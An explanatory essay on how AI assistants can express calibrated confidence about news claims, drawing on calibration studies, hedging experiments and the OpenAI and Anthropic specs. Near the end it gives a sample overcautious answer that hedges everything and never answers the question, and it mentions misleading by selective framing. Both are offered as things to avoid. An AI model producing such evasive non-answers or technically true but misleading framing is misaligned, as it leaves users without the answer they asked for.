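Suppose an assistant says "0.8" about 1,000 claims, 100 of which it knows only from a press release. If 44 of those 100 and 756 of the other 900 prove true, the total is 800 and its calibration error is zero. Yet it was slightly underconfident about most claims and badly overconfident about the press-release claims. A user who asks about one of those is told 0.8 when the right figure is 0.44.

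Real models make errors that cancel out in this way. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was modest because the models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but underconfident on easy ones.

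In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they gave an average of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When the margin was wide, they tended to give probabilities that were too low. People show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

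Michael and colleagues didn't test news claims. But claims known only from a press release are probably harder to judge than most of what people ask about, so the same effect would make a model overconfident about them. A developer can check for this by measuring calibration separately for each evidential status.

### Getting a confidence level out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly those words. This understates the probability of the answer itself when there is more than one way to word it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing and divide the probability between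 them. One way around this is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". Outsiders can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models.

Another method measures how stable the model's answer is by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checking how often the answers agree. A refined version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

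The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but it measures only what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the number may reflect a communication style the model learned in training.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, using DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen3 models. This table gives average results for three of the methods on open-ended questions, first with one answer per question and then with confidence averaged over five answers. The discrimination score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

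| How the model expressed confidence | Discrimination, one answer → five | Calibration error, one answer → five |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, converted to numbers | 0.70 → 0.79 | 25 → 15 points |
| One number, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.72 → 0.81 | 23 → 12 points |
| Numbers for rival answers and "none of the above" | 0.77 → 0.83 | 14 → 9 points |

Hedging words were the weakest signal, so a model's spontaneous "probably" is a poor guide to how likely its answer is to be right. Listing rival answers worked best of the three, perhaps because it makes the model compare them. For the nap story, the obvious rival explanation is that the nappers were already healthier.

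Averaging over several answers usually helped. But on questions about short passages, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, averaging raised its calibration error with a single number from 1 point to 11, because an occasional stray answer pulled down confidence that was already about right.

### Why a repeated falsehood looks certain

Suppose an assistant has read twelve reprints saying that naps prevent strokes, and accepts the claim. Asked whether naps prevent strokes, it gives "yes" a high token probability. It also answers "yes" all twenty times if asked twenty times, and says 95% if asked how sure it is. All three results measure how firmly the model holds to its answer, which came from the reprints. Treating these results as three pieces of evidence for the claim repeats the mistake of counting the twelve reprints as twelve sources.

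In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly such signals fail. They asked several models trivia and science questions and collected 15 extra answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers repeated it. They then tested how well different signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. These are the discrimination scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

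| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was the best signal for errors that varied across repeated answers, but it did worse than chance on errors that stayed the same. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. Tan and colleagues didn't test stated confidence numbers, though the self-judgment in the middle row is similar. Their models also didn't read any documents, so the errors came from training. A false report in the search results should also produce consistent errors, since every repeated answer draws on the same pages.

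Agreement between answers is harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability was 49% with reasoning and 30% without.

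Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which a model got fewer than half its answers right fell from 37% to 14%. But the remaining mistakes looked more like knowledge. In the smaller model, a high token probability for the answer was associated with being right when reasoning was off, but with being wrong when it was on.

Asking a different model helps with errors that come from training. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, and Tan and colleagues improved detection of such errors by adding signals from inside a second model. A second model should help much less when both have read the same false wire story. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models from six companies searched the same folder of documents and tended to fail on the same questions.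 The correlation was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional regrading.

An assistant has to base its confidence in a claim like the one about naps on where the claim came from. Asking the model again won't reveal that the study was observational if that isn't in any of the pages it read.

### How well stated confidence works now

*ConfidenceBench* put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best scores came from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would expect 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, so a recently released model can still score badly.

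Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models generally gave a confidence of 25%, which is appropriate for a blind guess, although more than 25% of their guesses were correct. A false news report is a harder test because the question looks answerable and the pages contain an answer.

Sánchez's experiment is closer to what an assistant does with news. Sánchez asked models 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each. In one condition the models had only the documents containing the answers, and in the other they had to find those documents among many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Since all its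 answers fall in one bin, its calibration error is the difference, 15.6 points. The gap was similar when it had to search.

Anthropic's Fable 5 came much closer. In its largest group of answers, those it gave a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 95% of the time when given only the relevant documents, with an average confidence of 94.5%. When it had to search, it was right 89% of the time, with an average confidence of 93.5%. The good result in this group obscured a poor one among the 46 answers it gave a confidence in the eighties, of which only 30 (65%) were right.

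These figures exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat, because the grading program rejected some correct answers over their format, such as how a date was written. When the six models had to search, they gave a confidence of 80 or more to 72% of the answers originally graded wrong. The provisional regrading reduced that to about half. The test is also small, and its one author works for a company in the field. Still, a stated confidence of 98% from such a model is not a reason to skip checking the source.

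### From numbers to words

Intelligence analysts have been trying to attach numbers to words since the 1950s. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American analyst Sherman Kent describes a 1951 official estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

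Kent and a colleague drew up a scale of 11 phrases, but cut it to five when they realised that the evidence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets out the current American scale, which has seven levels. It is a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

| ICD 203 phrase | Range | Kent's nearest phrase | Kent's figure |
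|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | | |
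| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 |

The 0.2 estimate for naps is on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An assistant can choose between them by considering how precise its estimate is. If anything from 0.1 to 0.4 would be defensible, "unlikely" fits better because it covers most of that range.

Kent reserved "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned phrases like "serious possibility" and "just possible". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would read the words loosely, no matter how carefully the writer chose them. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

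Later research supports the poets on how people read such expressions. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey for the CIA that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, cites studies in which the meaning of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

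People take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or serious. They read "possible" as more likely for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common. A reader might take "a possible stroke" as a stronger warning than the writer intended.

### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that might be biased. For someone who starts with no idea of the bias, the best estimate of the chance that the next toss is a head is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. This gives 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is a head, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.6, while the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.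 Similarly, a 50% estimate that a minister will resign may rest on one anonymous remark or on a week of reporting, and only the first should shift much when another report arrives.

ICD 203 requires analysts to express likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the probability of the event. The directive uses "confidence" to mean the strength of the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two. For the nap story, an assistant following the directive might say that naps probably don't prevent strokes, and then say in another sentence that its confidence is low because it found only one observational study.

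The rule hasn't ended the confusion among analysts. Researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 that agencies still disagreed about how to set confidence levels and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". Probability and confidence aren't fully independent. The researchers call it plausible to say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. A probability near 0 or 1 usually needs strong evidence, so estimates based on weak evidence should stay away from the extremes.

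Language models handle the strength of evidence less reliably than the probability. Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed individually or as totals, and then added new tosses to see how far the models' estimates would move. For an ideal reasoner, the old evidence would be worth 64 new tosses in either form. For the models, it was worth between 20 and 53 when listed individually and between 9 and 151 as totals, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the figure was between 58 and 67. An assistant that follows a story over several searches should therefore keep a record of the reports behind its estimate, not just the estimate.

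Putting the strength of evidence into words is harder still. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on whether their stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and lost points for phrases they never used.

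GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases differed from experts' definitions by only 8 percentage points on average. Most of the other models were small, and they did much worse, typically overstating the likelihood. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing middling phrases like "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were.

The certainty test was partly unfair. Even in the most scattered sets, the estimates typically lay within about 7 percentage points of their average, so "completely uncertain" didn't fit any set, yet models lost marks for not using it. Rescoring the same answers by the spread of the estimates raised GPT-5.4 to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. Such phrases also have no accepted scale, unlike "likely". An assistant can avoid the problem by describing the evidence, because "one observational study of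 4,000 adults" is more informative than "somewhat uncertain".

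## Wording the answer so that readers understand it

By now the assistant believes that naps probably don't prevent strokes, and it has a few sentences to say so. Accurate wording isn't always enough, because readers in experiments have misunderstood several of the phrases that scientists and journalists use to be careful.

### Six choices and when to make them

An assistant can state a claim plainly, attribute it, hedge it, describe its basis, date it or say what is missing. It should start from the plain statement and add to it only if the addition would leave the reader with a more accurate belief.

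| Choice | When to make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State it plainly | The evidence is strong and no well-informed party disputes it | "Smoking causes lung cancer." |
| Attribute it | The speaker's identity affects how far to believe the claim, or the statement is itself the news | "The company says its trial succeeded." |
| Hedge it | The assistant has weighed the evidence and still has real doubt | "The drug probably works." |
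| Describe its basis | The kind of evidence limits what the claim can mean | "The researchers recorded who napped but didn't assign anyone to nap." |
| Date it | The answer could change, or already has | "UK unemployment was 3.9% in June to August 2019." |
| Say what is missing | Readers would assume that it exists, and it could reverse the answer | "The company hasn't published its data." |

Many answers need two or three of these. If a company announces a successful trial but publishes nothing, the assistant should attribute the claim to the company and say that the data are unpublished.

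Plain assertion comes first because unnecessary caution also misleads people. "According to health authorities, smoking causes lung cancer" suggests that some well-informed people disagree, and "smoking may cause lung cancer" understates the evidence. A reader who took either of these responsible-sounding sentences at face value would know less than one who read "smoking causes lung cancer."

How sure the assistant has to be before it drops the hedge depends on what a confident mistake would cost. To see how, give a right answer 2 points if the assistant states it plainly and 1 if it hedges, and take away 1 point for a hedged wrong answer and 4 for a plain one. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are:

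- **Plain:** 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4
- **Hedged:** *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The two are equal at *p* = 0.75, so the assistant should speak plainly above that. If a confident mistake loses 40 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.975. The points are invented, but they show how an assistant that is 80% sure could reasonably answer "no" to a question about a film's release date and "probably not" to one about strokes.

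### What reporting verbs imply

An assistant that attributes a claim has to choose a verb, and many verbs carry a judgment of the claim.

| Verb | What it implies | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Said, according to | The source made the statement | Almost anywhere |
| Found | The research really produced this result | What the researchers observed, not how they explain it |
| Showed, demonstrated | The evidence settles the matter | Strong evidence only |
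| Confirmed | The claim is true, and somebody was in a position to check it | A check by someone with separate knowledge |
| Suggests | The evidence points this way but is weak | A tentative result, with the reason it is tentative |
| Claimed | The writer has doubts | A claim the answer goes on to question, with reasons |
| Admitted | The claim is true and embarrassing to the speaker | Rarely, and only when both are clear |

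One way to test whether a sentence vouches for a claim is to add "but that's wrong" to it. "The university said naps cut strokes, but that's wrong" makes sense. "The university confirmed that naps cut strokes, but that's wrong" sounds like a contradiction, because by using "confirmed" the writer has already vouched for the claim.

Newsroom style guides have long preferred "said" because it is neutral, and they often warn reporters that "claimed" sounds sceptical. The same reasons apply to an assistant, which also often paraphrases a paraphrase. The verb can get stronger with each retelling even though nobody has learned anything new. If an assistant had relayed AP's missile alert as "a US official confirmed that Russian missiles hit Poland", it would have vouched for something false, whereas "said" would have been accurate. "Confirmed" is also wrong when a ministry's spokesman repeats the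 ministry's own figures, since nobody has checked them.

The verb that introduces a finding affects how conclusive readers think it is. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, describe earlier experiments in which students often rated a finding introduced by a verb like "shows" or "demonstrates" as at least as conclusive as the finding stated alone, while "suggests" tended to weaken it. So an assistant that writes "a study shows that naps prevent strokes" has attributed the claim but may well have made it more convincing.

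### When a true attribution misleads

Attribution protects the writer from having said anything false, but it doesn't protect the reader from believing it.

*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017), an article for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, reports that 81% of news articles in the 2014 Cardiff study of exaggerated health news overstated a correlational finding. That was the rate only when the press release had already overstated the finding, and the overall rate was about 39%. If an assistant wrote "according to the British Psychological Society's digest, 81% of news stories exaggerate such findings", it would correctly attribute the claim to a respectable source, but the user would still believe a figure about twice as high as the right one.

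The news brand an answer cites may strongly affect whether readers trust it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK about AI answers that cite a media brand. Among people who completely trusted the source, more than 90% trusted the answer, compared with around 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% of those who completely distrusted it. This is a correlation, and people who trust the media more may also trust AI more. But if it is even partly causal, "according to Reuters" makes some readers trust a claim more and others trust it less, regardless of the evidence for it.

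An assistant should name the party that made the claim, not the outlet that carried it. "Reuters reports that naps cut strokes" gives a press office's claim the credibility of Reuters. Whenever the assistant's own view differs from the claim, it should state that view in its own voice, right next to the attribution. "The university says naps may cut the risk of stroke, but its study can't show that" is much less likely to be misunderstood than the first half alone.

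#### Few users open the link

Many users may not see details that appear only in a cited source. In the same survey, only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, also by Reeves. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary on top and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

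AOP, a trade body for online publishers, commissioned this survey and published it as part of a study of how AI affects its members. Publishers lose traffic when people stop at the AI answer, so AOP has an interest in a low click-through figure and a high value for trusted brands. The percentages also reflect what people said they would do rather than counted clicks, and people may overstate their diligence. The Reuters Institute, which doesn't share AOP's commercial interest, found that somewhat under half of people who use chatbots for news habitually click through. On either figure, most users won't see a limitation that appears only on the linked page, so any limitation that matters has to be in the answer.

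### Which causal phrases readers tell apart

Scientists distinguish "naps are associated with fewer strokes" from "naps may cut strokes", because only the second describes naps as a possible cause. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments on whether readers make the same distinction. Participants read headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" and rated or ranked them by how far one thing caused the other.

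In the first experiment, 71 online participants read headlines about science, politics and sport. Fradera reports that, on a scale of 0 to 100, direct statements such as "makes" scored 75 or more, while "is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored around 50. Readers therefore took even the strictly correlational phrase to suggest a moderate amount of causation. Neither the topic nor a participant's level of science education made a difference.

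Later experiments added "can", "may", "might" and "could". Readers took "can make" as a fairly strong claim, a little below "makes". They treated the other three as interchangeable, and rated them no higher than a plain correlation. Adams and colleagues conclude that readers distinguish three groups of phrases:

- **Direct cause:** "makes", "increases", "cuts"
- **Can cause:** "can make", "can increase"
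- **Moderate cause:** "may", "might", "linked to", "associated with"

In a reanalysis of the news stories that Sumner and colleagues had collected, only about a fifth counted as exaggerated when changes within the last group were ignored.

The useful distinction for an assistant is between "cuts" and weaker wordings such as "may cut" and "is linked to." Replacing "cuts" with "may cut" will probably make readers believe the claim less. Replacing "may cut" with "is linked to" describes the study more accurately, but readers are unlikely to notice the difference, and they won't learn from it that nobody showed a cause.

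The standard scientific phrase "is associated with" may suggest causation even though it is meant to avoid doing so. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) used made-up medical words so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read a sentence such as "Themaglin is associated with a lower risk of Pneuben" and chose which of the two causes a change in the other. When the sentence said "lower risk", 94% chose the first item as the cause, and when it said "higher risk", 87% did. The choices should have split evenly if the wording implied nothing about cause.

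Participants may pick a cause only because they have to, so Gershman and Ullman ran a further study with 100 participants and added the option that some other factor caused both items. Most people still chose the first item as the cause when the sentence mentioned risk or probability. With the bare phrase "is associated with", slightly fewer than half (47%) chose a causal reading. Gershman and Ullman point out that some participants may have been responding to the direction of the sentence rather than to cause. Even so, "napping is associated with a lower risk of stroke" looks like a poor way to tell the public that naps might have no effect on stroke risk, though journal editors would accept it.

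Readers' existing beliefs also matter. *Communicating research findings* reports that many readers saw no major difference in causal meaning between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", and that their judgments were associated with their earlier beliefs about the subject. The evidence is modest because the study used a convenience sample and only three contexts, but it agrees with the other experiments. Changing the verb may not be enough for a user who has always thought naps are healthy.

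An assistant should state the limitation outright. For example, readers can understand "The researchers didn't choose who napped, so the nappers may have been healthier to begin with" without knowing a convention.

### How hedges affect trust

Many communicators worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, and then on the BBC News website.

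In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
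|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made it clear that the number was uncertain and barely reduced trust, while the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a full point. Pooling all four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Neither had much effect on trust in the people behind the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. It again found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source.

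People who read that unemployment fell "by an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than people who read "by 116,000" did. An assistant that only adds a word like "estimated" or "around" is therefore unlikely to make readers aware of the uncertainty.

Readers also noticed that the number was uncertain, but not how uncertain it was. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no detectable difference to how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did changing "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower".

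In the test on the BBC's website, an article reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9% from 3.8%, and some of the 1,531 readers also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They rated the figure as a little more uncertain than other readers did (3.56 against 3.31) and trusted it about as much. The range includes 3.8%, so unemployment may not have risen at all, but few people would work that out while skimming the news. An assistant with the same figures could say, "The official estimate went from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the change is too small to be sure that unemployment rose."

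A fall in trust isn't always a failure, since, as van der Bles and colleagues say, it is reasonable for people to trust a number less once they learn that it is uncertain. But the vague sentence reduced trust far more than a range describing the same uncertainty. These experiments dealt with uncertainty about a number, not with the quality of the evidence behind a claim. "One observational study" may plausibly have the same advantages over "somewhat uncertain" as a range does, but the experiments didn't test this.

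### What people infer from an AI's tone

A model has some internal measure of confidence, but its user normally sees only the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and the confidence users place in them after reading the prose.

The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered the rest, which were trivia. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. People reading the models' ordinary explanations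 scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step down clearly lowered people's confidence, for all three models. When the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at spotting wrong answers. So a first-person hedge helps people judge answers, provided that it varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

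It didn't make people's own choices more accurate. Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and most knew too little about the subject to do better alone. Readers who know that an answer is uncertain have a reason to look further, but they still don't know what is true. An assistant can help them by adding the reason for its doubt.

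Length itself also affected people's confidence, which was higher for long explanations than for short ones and lowest when the model gave only its answer and its level of confidence. The longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that surrounds a weak claim with three paragraphs of background may therefore make readers believe it more, even if the background is all true. The models in this study are old, but the result is about how people read, which has changed less than the models have.

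### Sweeping statements in the present tense

"Naps prevent strokes" has no hedge, no number and no limit on whom it applies to. Linguists call such a sentence a generic. Readers have to guess whether it means that naps prevent some strokes in some people or that they protect everybody.

Peters and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, to rate one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion was written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings on the same scales from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

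Overall, the past tense made a conclusion seem less widely applicable than a generic statement did, by 0.36 points, but very slightly more credible, by 0.05. Hedging lowered perceived applicability by 0.30 points and credibility by 0.14. An assistant that writes "people who napped had fewer strokes" can therefore expect readers to apply the finding less broadly without believing it less. However, the past tense can mislead readers about treatments, because "the drug was effective" might suggest that it no longer is.

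People and models differed in how broadly they interpreted the same generics. Psychologists interpreted them less broadly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers by 0.48. ChatGPT-5 interpreted them more broadly than laypeople did, by 0.25 points, and DeepSeek by 0.53. ChatGPT-5 also rated them a full point more credible than laypeople did. A scientist may write a generic expecting colleagues to infer its limits, but when a model repeats it to lay readers, they are less likely to infer them.

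The models' ratings are consistent with the wording ChatGPT-5 chose, though they don't show that the models believe anything. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants preferred "this study suggests that" and only 6% preferred a generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often explaining that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants.

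Most participants disliked "might" as well. One wrote that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all". This is a fair complaint, since anyone could say that naps might prevent strokes without having studied the question. From "the study suggests", readers at least learn that there was a study, though some participants found "suggests" vague too.

### Hedging everything

The strongest complaint about careful wording is that an assistant that hedges every sentence tires its users, who learn to skip the hedges. The skipping follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims have good support and are true 95% of the time, while the other 20 have poor support and are true 40% of the time.

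| What the assistant hedges | Hedged claims that are true | Unhedged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poorly supported claims | 40% | 95% |
| Those and half of the well-supported ones | 77% | 95% |
| Everything | 84% | None to compare |

A hedge is a serious warning in the top row but means nothing in the bottom row. There, a user who has noticed that hedged claims usually hold up will reasonably believe the next one, even if it comes from a press release, so the assistant's "may" about the naps does no good.

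The evidence that caveats bore people is weaker. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave participants short science stories with no caveat, with a sentence calling for more research, or with that sentence and a specific reason. On a scale of 0 to 100, the general caveat made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident, and the specific one about 19. Interest ratings hardly changed. Another group of participants found the stories equally easy to understand with and without caveats, and journalism students in a mock newsroom were no less willing to publish a press release with a caveat.

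Each of these stories had only one caveat, at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel about six caveats in a paragraph, or about an assistant that adds one to every answer for a year. OpenAI's customers seem to be tired of caveats. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Users objected to too much certainty as well as too much caution, so they weren't simply asking for bolder answers.

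Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. A story about testosterone and empathy ended with the phrase "one caveat to the findings" and an irrelevant remark about activity in a part of the brain. Readers still rated the researchers about 6 points less confident. The same remark had no such effect when it began with "In an exciting development". Bott and colleagues take this as encouragement to include a caveat even if many readers won't follow it. For an assistant, the result is also a warning, because a standard disclaimer will lower people's confidence a little whether or not it is relevant to the claim. A specific caveat had about three times the effect, and it gives readers something to think about.

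So the objection holds for blanket hedging, but it doesn't justify dropping the hedge from a weak claim. Readers will take hedges on weak claims seriously only if the assistant states strong claims plainly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The document ranks its rules. In the February 2025 edition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the lowest rank. In the October edition, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to never letting customization or personalization override anything above a guideline. A setting that gives ChatGPT a more casual personality could therefore make it express uncertainty less often, but could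 not permit it to lie.

Earlier editions also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The invented points near the start of this section follow the same order, with 0 for no answer. The order alone doesn't settle when to hedge, because the threshold depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one.

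OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises matter for secondhand news because users often build a headline into their question. Someone who asks "How long should I nap to prevent a stroke?" assumes that napping prevents strokes, and a reply of "about 20 minutes" would endorse that claim without stating it.

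In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. It treats this as part of honesty, which it wants Claude to maintain almost without exception. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude would break this rule by writing "the university says naps may cut the risk of stroke" if it knew that the study couldn't show this and deliberately left that limitation out. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

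OpenAI and Anthropic want similar answers, and both object to hedging for its own sake. But OpenAI made the duty to convey uncertainty a default that other instructions can adjust, while Anthropic ties it to a near-absolute rule. In principle, a business that asked for a confident sales voice should get fewer hedges from ChatGPT's underlying model than from Claude.

Rules like these mostly address whether what a model writes matches what it takes to be true. A model that takes a headline to be true after reading twelve reprints could write "naps prevent strokes" without any such mismatch. Published rules also describe a developer's goals, but auditors have found that assistants often sound more certain about the news than they should.

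### Three answers about naps

A user asks, "Do naps prevent strokes?" An overconfident assistant might reply:

> Yes. Studies confirm that an afternoon nap prevents strokes, according to more than a dozen news outlets.

Almost every word needs changing. "Yes" is the wrong answer for a claim with a probability of about 0.2. There was one study, not several. "Confirm" presents the claim as established, and "prevents" is among the phrases that readers take as most strongly causal. Users may apply the finding to everyone because the sentence is in the present tense and states no limits. The dozen outlets all reprinted one story.

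An assistant that has learned to fear such mistakes might write this instead:

> Some reports suggest that napping might be linked to a lower risk of stroke in some people, but more research may be needed. You may want to talk to a doctor before changing your sleep habits.

Nothing here is false, but the user asked a yes-or-no question and didn't get an answer. "Some reports" doesn't identify the source. "Suggest", "might" and "associated" all hedge the same claim without explaining why it is doubtful. Worse, "associated with a lower risk" is close to the wording that most of Gershman and Ullman's participants took as causal, so the user may still conclude that naps help. The remaining sentences would fit nearly any health question, and advice to see a doctor about an afternoon nap looks automatic.

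A better answer is about as long:

> Probably not. The headlines come from one study of 4,000 adults, in which people who took afternoon naps had fewer strokes. The researchers didn't choose who napped, so the nappers may just have been healthier to begin with. I didn't find a trial that tested whether napping itself helps.

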